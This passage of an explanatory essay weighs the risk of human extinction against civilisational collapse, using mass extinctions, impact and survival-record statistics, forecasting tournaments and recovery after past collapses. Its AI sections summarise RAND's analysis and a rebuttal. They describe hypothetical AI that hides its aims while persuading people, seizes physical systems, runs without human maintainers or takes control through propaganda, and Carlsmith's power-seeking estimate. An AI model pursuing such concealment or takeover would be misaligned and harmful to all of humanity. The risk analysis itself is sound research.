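| Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum | 0.6–1.7 | 10,200–12,200 |
| Human emissions | About 10 | About 700 since 1850 |

The total matters as well as the rate. At 10 gigatonnes a year, it would take 3,600 years to match the Permian-Triassic release, but known reserves of coal, oil and gas hold only about 1,000 gigatonnes. Burning all of them could still do great damage, partly because plants, animals and the ocean would have little time to adjust.

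The later event is a useful check on the analogy because it didn't cause a mass extinction. The world warmed by about 5–8°C, and 30–50% of the species of foraminifera (single-celled organisms that build shells) on the deep seabed died out. On land, many mammals became smaller and moved to new areas, but relatively few species died out. Land animals can therefore survive a large release of carbon even when it kills off many deep-sea species.

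Raia and colleagues are more pessimistic about the present. They expect warming and oxygen loss to cause marine extinctions as severe as those of the worst ancient warming events, and think the risk on land could be higher than in any of those events because people are also destroying habitats. Their forecast covers species in general. For humans, the most direct consequences would be failing fisheries, poor harvests and mass migration, which could contribute to a collapse without threatening everyone.

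### The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs

Volcanoes probably drove five of the six largest mass extinctions, according to *Estimating survival probability using the terrestrial extinction history*. The exception was the end-Cretaceous extinction 66 million years ago, when an asteroid about 10 kilometres wide struck what is now Mexico. The impact killed much faster than the Siberian eruptions did, so it is a better guide to a sudden catastrophe.

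Brian Toon describes the impact in the Future of Life Institute's *Brian Toon on Nuclear Winter, Asteroids, Volcanoes, and the Future of Humanity* (2022). Rock thrown up by the collision fell back through the atmosphere worldwide, glowing hot enough to set forests on fire. The fires produced about 15,000 Tg of soot, 100 times as much as the worst case in studies of nuclear war. Toon thinks light at the ground fell to the level of a moonless night, which would have stopped plants and plankton from growing and starved the animals that depended on them.

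One estimate is that the whole Cretaceous–Paleogene extinction took about ten years. Rocks can date it only to within about 50,000 years, so the estimate is based on the size of the airborne particles, most of which would have fallen out of the air in a year or two. Fossils also support a rapid extinction that reached even the far south. In Antarctica, the most common molluscs vanish just below the layer that marks the impact, according to *Macrofossil evidence for a rapid and severe Cretaceous–Paleogene mass extinction in Antarctica*. Rarer species seem to disappear earlier, but this is probably because their last members left no fossils.

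All the dinosaurs except birds died out, and hardly any land animal heavier than about 25 kilograms survived. Toon estimates that only about 10% of mammal species survived, probably small ones that lived in burrows.

### Would people survive another impact like it?

An adult human weighs more than twice that limit, so one might expect us to share the fate of the large animals. Like them, we need a lot of food, have few young and can't easily hide from heat or cold. Ord counts an impact of this size as a threat to human survival.

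But body size probably mattered mainly because large animals could not find enough food or shelter. People can store grain, heat buildings and go underground. Salotti (2022), in *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact*, argues that a 10-kilometre asteroid could threaten large populations but would leave some places where people could survive, and stresses how well technology has helped humans adapt.

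Salotti doesn't calculate how long food would last, but Toon's figure of about 60 days of stored grain worldwide allows a rough estimate. Grain that would feed 8.3 billion people for 60 days could feed about 136 million for ten years. If fire, spoilage, looting and panic destroyed or used up 99.9% of it, the rest could still feed 136,000 people for ten years, more than the 80,000 at the upper end of Rodriguez's danger range. The survivors would also need to keep hold of the grain, save seed for planting, and stay warm and healthy in the dark.

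Toon doubts that people could cope with even a nuclear winter, and expects that most would starve within months. Small groups with large stores of food might still survive, so the extinction of the dinosaurs doesn't show that we would die out too. But an asteroid impact like the one that killed them would put much more soot in the air than a nuclear war, so the chance that every group would die must be much higher.

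Salotti thinks only a much larger object, about 100 kilometres wide, would leave no safe place on the surface. Energy rises with the cube of the diameter, so it would carry 1,000 times the energy of the one that killed the dinosaurs. It would fill the air with hot rock vapour, boil the upper ocean and heat the surface by up to several hundred degrees. The only survivors would be in deep shelters, where they might have to stay for decades or centuries. In *Long Term Shelters to Avoid Humanity Extinction* (2023), Salotti suggests that people might manage decades underground, but in his earlier paper he calls extinction highly probable.

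Impacts of either size are very unlikely soon. Astronomers have found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide, and Ord puts the chance of one hitting the Earth in the next century at 1 in 120,000. Most asteroids over a kilometre wide are far smaller than the one that killed the dinosaurs. The largest known object that might hit us, 1950 DA, is 1.3 kilometres wide and could not hit before 2880. It would release about 1/450 of the energy of a 10-kilometre asteroid at the same speed. Scientific American's *Will Humans Ever Go Extinct?* describes a calculation that, with six months' warning, nuclear explosives could break up even a 10-kilometre asteroid.

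Comets from the outer solar system are harder to prepare for, because astronomers might have less than five years' warning. Salotti estimates a chance of about 1 in 450 billion that a comet 100 kilometres wide will strike in the next hundred years.

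## What does humanity's long survival show, and about which outcome?

*Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years, which is strong evidence that natural causes of extinction are rare. This evidence covers hazards that nobody has discovered, since they could have killed our ancestors as easily as known ones. Adding up the risks from asteroids, eruptions and other known natural hazards would miss them. Humanity's long survival is very weak evidence about collapse, because industrial civilisation has existed for only about 250 years.

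### How a survival record limits the risk

Suppose extinction has the same small chance *m* of happening every year. The chance of surviving for *T* years is then about

P(survival) = e^(−mT)

If the yearly risk of human extinction from natural causes were 1 in 1,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be e^(−200), which is practically zero, so the true risk must be much lower. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculated how high the risk could be before our survival became implausible. At 1 in 87,000 a year, humanity would have had about a 10% chance of lasting this long. At 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been about one in a million. They conclude that the yearly risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000.

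The earlier the starting date, the lower the limit. Fossils from Morocco that may be early modern humans are about 315,000 years old, and the genus *Homo*, which includes our extinct close relatives, is about 2 million years old. The table lists the limits that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated for extinction, along with limits for the collapse of industrial civilisation calculated with the same formula.

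| What has survived | Years | Yearly risk that makes this survival 10% likely | Yearly risk that makes it one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, counting the Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |
| Industrial civilisation | 250 | 1 in 109 | 1 in 18 |

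The genus *Homo* has survived for 2 million years, but *Homo habilis*, *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals all died out in that time. The genus's survival therefore limits the chance of losing every human species, not the chance of losing any one of them. However, the fossil record suggests that a typical species in our wider family lasted about 970,000 years, so a yearly extinction risk of around one in a million is plausible for a single species too.

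The record also limits how deadly particular events can have been. If supereruptions happen about once every 17,000 years, as Rougier's team estimated, our species has lived through about 12. Had each one carried an 18% chance of extinction, we would have had only about a 10% chance of surviving them all. Our survival is still consistent with a substantial risk of extinction from each supereruption, so we can learn more about the danger of a single one from climate simulations and the evidence from Toba.

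The fact that a disaster has not happened only puts an upper limit on its risk, which could be anywhere below that limit, even zero. The physicist Kent (2003) made this point about safety arguments for particle colliders in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. He suggests asking whether we would accept the risk if it were as high as the limit. A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 is about 1 in 870 per century, which is low but hardly negligible when the outcome is everyone's death.

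### The same calculation for industrial civilisation

By Rodriguez's test, industrial civilisation has never collapsed worldwide. But its 250-year record is 800 times shorter than humanity's 200,000-year one, so the 10% limit on the yearly risk of collapse is 800 times weaker, at 1 in 109, which would mean a 60% chance of collapse within a century. At a yearly risk of 1 in 361, industrial civilisation would have had an even chance of lasting this long, and the chance of collapse in the next hundred years would be about 24%. Nothing in the record shows that the risk is this high, but we can't rule it out.

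Even counting 250 years is generous, because in the 1770s most people grew their own food and few depended on factories or distant suppliers. If we count only from 1945, the upper limit on the chance of collapse rises to 1 in 35 a year. Counting all 10,000 years of farming societies would lower it to about 1 in 4,300, but for most of that time societies were separate enough that one could collapse without bringing down the rest.

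Some researchers want a best guess instead of a limit. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, uses a formula that puts the yearly risk of an event at 1/(3*n*) if it has not happened in *n* years. This gives about 1 in 600,000 for human extinction and 1 in 750 for the collapse of industrial civilisation, or about 12% per century for collapse. With so little data, these estimates depend mostly on the choice of formula.

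None of these figures covers hazards that people have created recently. Humanity's survival for 200,000 years without nuclear weapons is no evidence that it can survive with them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If 0.1% of nuclear wars led to extinction, the risk that year would have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes. The 0.1% is hypothetical, but the example illustrates how easily a new hazard could exceed the natural risk.

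### Could we just be lucky survivors?

The main objection to this reasoning is that nobody can observe a world in which humanity has died out. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) describe a universe in which a cosmic disaster typically sterilises each region every 10,000 years. Any observers there would be on a planet that had escaped so far, and might wrongly conclude that such disasters were rare.

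Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, calculate how much survival can bias estimates of risk. Suppose a catastrophe had a 50% chance of happening during some past period, and a 90% chance of killing everyone if it did. Only 9% of the worlds that still have observers would have the catastrophe in their past, so observers who relied on their own history would underestimate its chance by a factor of 5.5. If the catastrophe always killed everyone, no observer would ever find one in the past, however common it was. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates from history for events like that.

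Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that high extinction rates would still show in the length of a species' history. Suppose a species can study its own past only after some chance development, such as language or writing, that usually takes a very long time. If species like ours typically died out after 1,000 years, nearly all of those that developed science would have done so unusually fast and would have about 1,000 years of history, whereas we have 200,000. In this model, correcting for the bias weakens the 10% limit from 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 53,000 at worst.

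This reply fails if science can't develop until humans have existed for some fixed time, such as 195,000 years. All observers would then have a long history behind them, however dangerous their world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed time implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

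That evidence is suggestive, but people who made art may still have been far from developing science. Farming, which came before writing and cities, began only after the last ice age, and Baum notes that the mild climate may have been crucial. Our species had lived through just one earlier warm period, from about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago. If science needed a warm period, only the years since that one ended count as evidence, and the 10% limit becomes about 1 in 50,000. This is close to the worst case in the model of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, but it holds only if people had a reasonable chance of developing science in the earlier warm period.

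Other species are better evidence, because our existence depends much less on whether they survived. The highest fossil-based estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species each year, or a yearly risk of about 1 in 560,000 for each species. Even a broad count of 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years gives only about one every 30 million years. If natural disasters often killed off widespread animals and we had merely been lucky, we would expect many more extinctions among our relatives.

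Survivors tend to see fewer disasters than the true rate would suggest, but Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this bias makes essentially no difference. He compares two studies of people on a Mediterranean diet. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians, the absence of fatal heart attacks among them is weak evidence for the diet, because the researcher chose people who were still alive. If the researcher picks ten young people at random and all of them reach 100, that is good evidence for the diet. Thomas argues that humanity's long survival is evidence of the second kind. Having survived so long is itself a reason to think the rate of disasters is low, and he argues that this cancels out the bias. His argument depends on how people should treat their own existence as evidence, which philosophers still dispute, so the evidence from other species is safer support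 for a low rate.

Tegmark and Bostrom get around their own objection by using the Earth's formation date, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. If cosmic disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier, because a planet that formed late would have had more time to be destroyed first. They calculate that such disasters strike a habitable planet less than about once in a billion years. This limit covers only events that permanently sterilise a planet, so it doesn't apply to an eruption or a disease that killed every human but left other life intact.

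The objection matters much less for collapse. A worldwide collapse in the past would have left survivors, whose descendants could have found the ruins. So we can trust the record of industrial civilisation, but it is very short.

### Old hazards and a new kind of society

Calculations of natural extinction risk assume that the risk has stayed the same or fallen. Baum accepts that natural hazards have changed little over human history, but points out that the human population has changed enormously.

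Solar storms are Baum's clearest example. In 1859 one disrupted telegraph systems, and estimates of how often storms of that size occur range from once a century to once every 500 years. At those rates, our species has lived through between 400 and 2,000, nearly all without any harm. Even stronger storms struck in 775 and 994, long before power networks existed. Today a storm like the one in 1859 could damage power networks, satellites and pipelines, and some studies put the cost in the trillions of dollars, with recovery taking several years. Those studies don't suggest that civilisation would collapse, but Baum says researchers had not examined that question directly.

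Disease is a harder case because it could affect the risk of extinction as well as collapse. A deadly pathogen might have killed a whole band of early foragers and spread no further, leaving no trace for archaeologists. The same pathogen could now cross the world by plane. Baum concludes that humanity's long survival is consistent even with a high risk of extinction from natural pandemics today.

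Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that modern travel could make natural diseases more dangerous, but argue that humanity's survival record still helps us judge the risk. Someone who thinks natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must also think that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times as dangerous, or 870 times if we use the limit for the genus *Homo*. This doesn't refute the claim, but a supporter would have to explain such a large increase.

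Natural events could also set off human-made catastrophes. In 1967 a solar storm interfered with an American early-warning radar, and US forces suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming it before an attack. A small asteroid exploding in the air could cause a similar mistake.

Humanity is safer in some ways than it was 100,000 years ago, because there are far more people, they live in many more places, and they can store food and track asteroids. Baum grants this, and agrees that any common natural hazard is probably survivable, since humanity has lasted so long. His caution is therefore strongest for collapse, where the long record is almost no help, and weaker for extinction, except perhaps from disease.

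### Extrapolating from past disasters

Another method starts from the disasters that did happen. Small wars, epidemics and earthquakes are common and large ones are rare, and the economist Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, uses the pattern to estimate how often even larger ones might occur. For many hazards, the chance of an event with a severity above *s* roughly follows a power law:

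P(S > s) = k × s^(−α)

Here *k* is a constant and *α* determines how quickly large events become rare. For war deaths, *α* is about 0.41, so wars at least ten times as deadly are still 39% as frequent. Measured this way, the deadliest wars account for most of the expected deaths. For deaths from measles and whooping cough, *α* is only 0.26. Floods and tornadoes have values above 1, so their largest events matter less.

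The curve can't continue forever, because no disaster can kill more people than there are. Hanson tries two ways of ending it. In one version, everyone dies once the curve reaches the size of the world's population, and he estimates the chance of this at roughly 1 in 1,000 a year for wars. In the other, people differ in how well they can resist a disaster, for example because some live far away or have more food in store. The number of deaths, *D*, is then given by

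1/D = 1/S + 1/T

where *S* is the death toll the curve predicts and *T* is the total population. A disaster for which the curve predicts exactly *T* deaths would kill only half of all people, and it would take a prediction of 99 times *T* to kill 99%. In this version, the yearly chance of a war that killed everyone is less than 1 in 3 million. The chance that fewer than 100 people would survive, which he treats as too few to save the species, is about 1 in 500,000.

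The two versions of the curve differ by only about a third for a war that kills at least half of humanity, but by a factor of about 500 for one that leaves fewer than 100 survivors. No war in the data came close to killing everyone, so we can't tell from the data which version is right. The curve is therefore somewhat useful for estimating the risk of a global catastrophe, but an estimate of extinction risk depends almost entirely on how the researcher chooses to end the curve.

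Earthquakes are an example of how misleading the abrupt ending can be. According to Hanson, earthquake deaths follow the same slope as war deaths but are a third as frequent, so the abrupt ending implies a yearly chance of about 1 in 3,000 that an earthquake will kill everyone. But an earthquake shakes only one region, and our species would have had practically no chance of surviving 200,000 years of a constant risk that high.

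Armies need food, fuel and people to keep fighting, and an epidemic slows when the remaining people seldom meet. A war that has killed 90% of humanity may therefore be much less able to kill the rest than the curve suggests. New technology could instead make wars deadlier than the curve suggests, since most of the wars in the record involved no nuclear or engineered biological weapons. Hanson warns that the curves are known to hold only within the range of the data and that other kinds of curve might fit better. He calls his own analysis "very crude".

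The method is also awkward to apply to collapse, because it counts deaths, while Rodriguez's test is whether systems such as power and transport still work. A severe solar storm might shut down power networks while killing few people at first. Hanson includes collapse as a cause of further deaths. In his example of a near-extinction, only one in 50 people who survive the initial disaster also survives the collapse that follows. He calls the line on his graph that produces this ratio speculative.

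## Which hazards remain candidates for extinction, and how likely do forecasters think they are?

Humanity's survival record and the pattern of past disasters are poor guides to the risks from new technologies such as engineered diseases and highly capable AI. Researchers trying to judge whether these could kill everyone have therefore worked through scenarios and asked forecasters for their best estimates.

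### A search for one convincing scenario

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. As project leader Michael Vermeer explains in Scientific American, he and two colleagues tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. One such scenario would refute the hypothesis, but a global catastrophe or a collapse of society did not count. The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, so much of their analysis applies equally to a human group with the same aim.

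The RAND researchers judged nuclear weapons insufficient to cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched every warhead in the world, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report's conclusion that there is "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints" and cause extinction this way.

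RAND found disease harder to dismiss. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, so a pathogen would have to kill well over 99.99% of people to cause extinction. The team concluded that an engineered disease could probably come much closer to killing everyone than any natural plague. The main obstacle would then be communities that cut themselves off, which an attacker would have to reach in some other way. RAND could not rule out extinction from such a pandemic, but could not tell whether it was likely.

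Climate-altering gases came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Vermeer's team did not expect ordinary climate change to cause extinction, because people could move, if necessary to the poles. But some other gases trap far more heat and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. If someone deliberately made them on a very large scale and evaded international monitoring, the whole planet could become too hot for people. The team calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that it is unclear how an AI would help bring it about, so the threat comes from the gases more than from AI.

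In any of these scenarios, according to RAND, an AI would need four things:

- extinction as an objective
- control over the physical systems involved
- the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI lacking any of the four would fail, though they think someone could plausibly build one with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The last requirement matters most for distinguishing collapse from extinction. AI today depends on power stations, data centres and technicians, and would almost certainly stop working if enough people died. An AI that caused a collapse would therefore tend to disable itself before it killed the survivors, unless robots could already do the maintenance.

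### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to humanity's survival, replied the following month in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). The group objects that RAND gave no reason why a very capable AI would confine itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change, and that people can't reliably predict the plans of something much smarter than they are. It adds that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, with a population of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that gained control in a similar way, perhaps with the help of propaganda and hired accomplices, could cause extinction later, by any means and at any pace.

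This is a good answer to RAND's point about isolated communities, which are hard to reach in a sudden attack but could be found by a power that had centuries to look. It is a weaker argument that extinction is likely. Few people died in the takeover of the Netherlands, but most Dutch people also survived the occupation. An AI that controlled the world would have disempowered humanity, but extinction would follow only if the AI wanted it or cared so little about people that it destroyed the conditions they need. The Observatory accepts that its scenario is speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it.

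### Shocks that fade and causes that keep going

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone describing how a hazard could cause extinction has to explain separately how the harm spreads, why nobody stops it and why no survivors adapt. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. Nuclear war and volcanic eruptions are most likely to fall short of extinction at the last step, because survivors with enough food could wait for conditions to improve. A hazard would be a stronger candidate for extinction if it outlasted the survivors' supplies, spread to places it did not reach at first, or adapted to what survivors do.

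| Hazard | Would it reach every refuge? | How long would it last? | Could it adapt to survivors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear blast and fallout | No | Mostly weeks | No |
| Nuclear winter | Yes, but unevenly | About ten years | No |
| Supervolcanic eruption | Yes, but unevenly | Several years | No |
| Engineered pandemic | Only if infection gets there | As long as it finds people to infect | Partly, by evolving or if someone directs it |
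| Extreme warming | Yes | Centuries or longer | No |
| Hostile AI | Possibly | Indefinitely | Yes |

Disease contributed to 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. The diseases that Europeans brought to the Americas killed an estimated 90% of the Indigenous population, but the survivors have millions of descendants today. An organism that could live in the wild, without needing people to spread it, would be more dangerous. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. They warned that such bacteria might evade predators and the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

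Extreme warming would last longest, but burning fossil fuels is unlikely to cause enough. The climate scientist Tapio Schneider and colleagues simulated a climate with about 1,300 parts per million of carbon dioxide, three times today's level. Low clouds that shade the oceans broke up, which added 8°C to the warming. If each doubling of carbon dioxide causes 2.5–4°C of warming, the UN climate panel's likely range, the total would be about 14–17°C, more than the roughly 10°C of the Permian-Triassic extinction. The simulation is very uncertain, though, and burning all known reserves of coal, oil and gas would raise carbon dioxide by less than 500 parts per million, to about 900, even if all the carbon stayed in the air. Kemp and colleagues call the worst outcomes of climate change "dangerously unexplored", while Ord thinks the direct risk of extinction is very low. The stronger gases in RAND's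 scenario are the more serious candidate.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to estimate the chances of catastrophe and extinction. There were 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 80 experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk. Participants wrote down their reasons and debated in teams. Because it will be decades before anyone can check a forecast for 2100, the institute rewarded people partly for predicting the other participants' answers.

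In these forecasts, a catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction reduces the population to below 5,000. The table gives each group's median forecasts for 2100, where "experts" are specialists in that hazard. The figures for AI come from Hadshar, and several of those for disease come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The last column in each half divides the extinction forecast by the catastrophe forecast, which gives a rough chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction.

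| Hazard | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Extinction | Implied chance that catastrophe becomes extinction | Experts: catastrophe | Extinction | Implied chance that catastrophe becomes extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 2% | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 1% | 33% |
| All causes | 9% | 1% | 11% | 20% | 6% | 30% |

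Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Their figures imply that about one in 54 nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about one in six AI catastrophes.

Forecasters who doubted that AI would kill everyone pointed out that some two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps 10,000 belong to uncontacted peoples, and that an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Others replied that an AI might kill them without hunting them, for example by cooling the planet to suit its computers. Older forecasts suggest that an AI catastrophe is even more likely to end in extinction. Experts surveyed in 2008 gave a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would kill a billion people this century, and the same chance that it would cause extinction.

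On nuclear weapons, participants disagreed most about nuclear winter. Luke Oman put the chance of extinction at no more than 1 in 10,000 for a war that produced 150 Tg of soot. Even the superforecasters' figure of 1 in 54 for a nuclear catastrophe looks high beside that, especially since many smaller wars would also count as catastrophes.

Experts thought an AI catastrophe almost six times as likely as superforecasters did, but the two groups nearly agreed on the chance that one would lead to extinction. For engineered pathogens, their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe differed less than fourfold, but their estimates of the chance that it would go on to kill nearly everyone differed almost thirtyfold.

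The experts' 33% for pathogens is hard to accept. A pandemic that killed 11% of people would count as a catastrophe, but it would have to kill more than 99.9999% to reach the extinction threshold. An expert could defend 33% only by thinking that engineered pandemics would usually be either contained early or almost totally lethal. The figure also comes from very few experts. The institute asked about pathogens in separate surveys because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information, and only 14 biorisk experts answered the survey before the tournament and seven the one after it.

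Dividing the median forecast for extinction by the median for catastrophe is also a crude way to estimate the chance that a catastrophe leads to extinction. Suppose three forecasters give 1%, 4% and 10% for catastrophe, and 0.1%, 0.04% and 5% for extinction. The medians are 4% and 0.1%, which implies a 2.5% chance. But dividing each forecaster's figures separately gives 10%, 1% and 50%, with a median of 10%. The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons could still hold despite an error of this size, because the superforecasters' figures differ almost tenfold, but small differences in the table mean little.

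The tournament did not ask about collapse, but one question was closely related. According to Williams, both groups gave about a 6% chance that world production of the main crops would fall by at least 70% within a three-year period by 2100. Most participants thought nuclear war was the most likely cause. The superforecasters' 6% estimate is about 80 times their estimate for extinction from nuclear weapons.

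### Later rounds

Forecasters stopped updating their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked them to assume that by 2070 AI would be able to replace human labour fully and cheaply. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. On the 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated progress in AI. The higher, conditional figures are therefore probably closer to what they would say now.

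The Forecasting Research Institute later surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about how AI might affect epidemics. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Participants expected AI to reach such capabilities by about 2030, but *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model could match the virologists within months of the survey.

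The higher figure should now apply by the experts' reasoning. The result is evidence that epidemics are becoming more likely, but not that any of them would kill everyone, since 100,000 deaths is about 1/8,300 of the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe.

### Ord's estimates

Ord's 2020 estimates cover unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia as well as extinction, so they should be higher than forecasts of extinction alone. He gave 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human aims, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. He offers these as order-of-magnitude estimates.

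For nuclear war, Ord's estimate is close to the superforecasters'. He gave 0.1% for the wider class of existential catastrophes, and they gave 0.074% for extinction. The nuclear experts' estimate of 0.55% is higher than his. Ord's estimate is 26 times the superforecasters' for AI and more than 300 times theirs for engineered pandemics.

The superforecasters and Ord probably disagree about how dangerous engineered pandemics are, because the wider definition can't easily explain the gap between their estimates. If the superforecasters were right about extinction and Ord about existential catastrophe, 99.7% of existential catastrophes from engineered pandemics would have to leave survivors who never recovered or were stuck in a dystopia. The corresponding share for AI is 96%, which is easier to believe because an AI could take permanent control without killing everyone.

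### Extinction or takeover?

Two AI researchers gave widely reported warnings in late 2026, one about human extinction and the other about an AI takeover. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported in September that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. In November, Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, had told a Toronto audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

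Hubinger's figure is for extinction and is far above the tournament's, in which even the AI experts gave only 1.1% by 2050. Christiano's warning is about losing control, which everyone might survive. Someone could accept both, because an AI that set out to kill everyone would probably have to take control first. But working out the chance of extinction from the chance of a takeover requires estimating what the AI would do next, and people could also use AI to cause extinction without a takeover.

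The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith built his estimate for 2070 from several steps. He gave a 65% chance that people will be able to build the kind of AI that could seek power, 80% that they will have strong incentives to, 40% that safe versions will be much harder to build, and 65% that some of these systems will then seek power in ways that do, say, over a trillion dollars of damage. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, so together they multiply to about 14%. His estimate for an existential catastrophe is 5%, which includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

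### How much weight the numbers can bear

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes a critic who says people who put odds on an AI catastrophe are "just giving you their gut feeling." This is a little unfair to the tournament's participants, who spent months on their reasons. But superforecasters have a track record mainly on questions that resolve within two years, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

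The choice of participants also affects the results. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which is unusually concerned about extinction risk. Just over half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of extinction from AI, with medians of 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among experts. They may have better judgement, or they may only know better what other forecasters think.

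The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates of extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found this in a survey of the public, which readers discussed in the comments on its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. When the institute asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples of small probabilities, the median estimate fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. Wording probably affects experts and superforecasters less, but the institute did not run the same test on them.

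The superforecasters' own figures don't fit together well either. Their medians for extinction from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other natural causes add up to about 0.5%, half of the 1% they gave for all causes. Medians need not add up, and some of the difference could come from hazards nobody listed. Their forecasts of when humanity will end suggest they expect the risk to fall. If it stayed at 1% for every 78 years, the period the tournament covered, there would be an even chance of extinction by about the year 7400, but the median superforecaster's answer was 15,000. For the experts, a constant risk would put the even chance at about 2900, but their answer was 6261.

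Comparisons between one group's forecasts are more reliable than the absolute figures, because a habit of guessing too high raises both forecasts. It may not raise them equally, though. People find it hard to express very small chances and tend to round them up, which would inflate forecasts of extinction more than forecasts of catastrophe. If so, the implied chances that a catastrophe leads to extinction are too high, most of all for nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, where the superforecasters' extinction figures are smallest.

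## Could a collapse be permanent, or lead to extinction later?

A catastrophe that left survivors could still destroy humanity's long-term potential if their descendants never regained a technological civilisation, or if a second disaster killed them all before they recovered. Researchers mostly expect people to farm again after a collapse, but disagree about whether industry would return.

*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) sorts humanity's possible futures into four kinds. Civilisation could carry on much as it is, suffer a catastrophe, transform itself through new technology, or spread into space. Survivors of a catastrophe might keep farming but lose industry, or lose both and live by hunting and gathering. From either state they could recover, stay there, or suffer another catastrophe. Those who recovered fully could still transform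 their technology or leave Earth.

Baum and colleagues doubt that a small population on a remote island could avoid a fatal disaster for thousands or millions of years, even if it lasted many generations. A collapse without recovery would therefore tend to end in extinction, though perhaps only after a very long time.

### What happened after earlier collapses

Scholars of past societies often use the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse, which Sabin Roman's *Theories and Models* gives as a rapid and significant loss of social and political complexity. Many societies have collapsed in this sense, but none of these collapses was worldwide.

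Between about 1200 and 1150 BC, Mycenaean Greece and the Hittite empire fell, and Egypt and Assyria grew much weaker. The Greeks stopped writing for about four centuries. They recovered the skill partly because their neighbours the Phoenicians had come through the crisis and still had writing, and the Greeks adapted the Phoenician alphabet.

The city of Rome did not pass its ancient peak population until the 1930s, some 1,400 years after the western Roman Empire fell. This figure comes from a video script by A Happier World that summarises the chapter on collapse in the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). One city is a poor measure of a whole civilisation, since the eastern half of the empire lasted until 1453 and Europe as a whole recovered long before Rome did.

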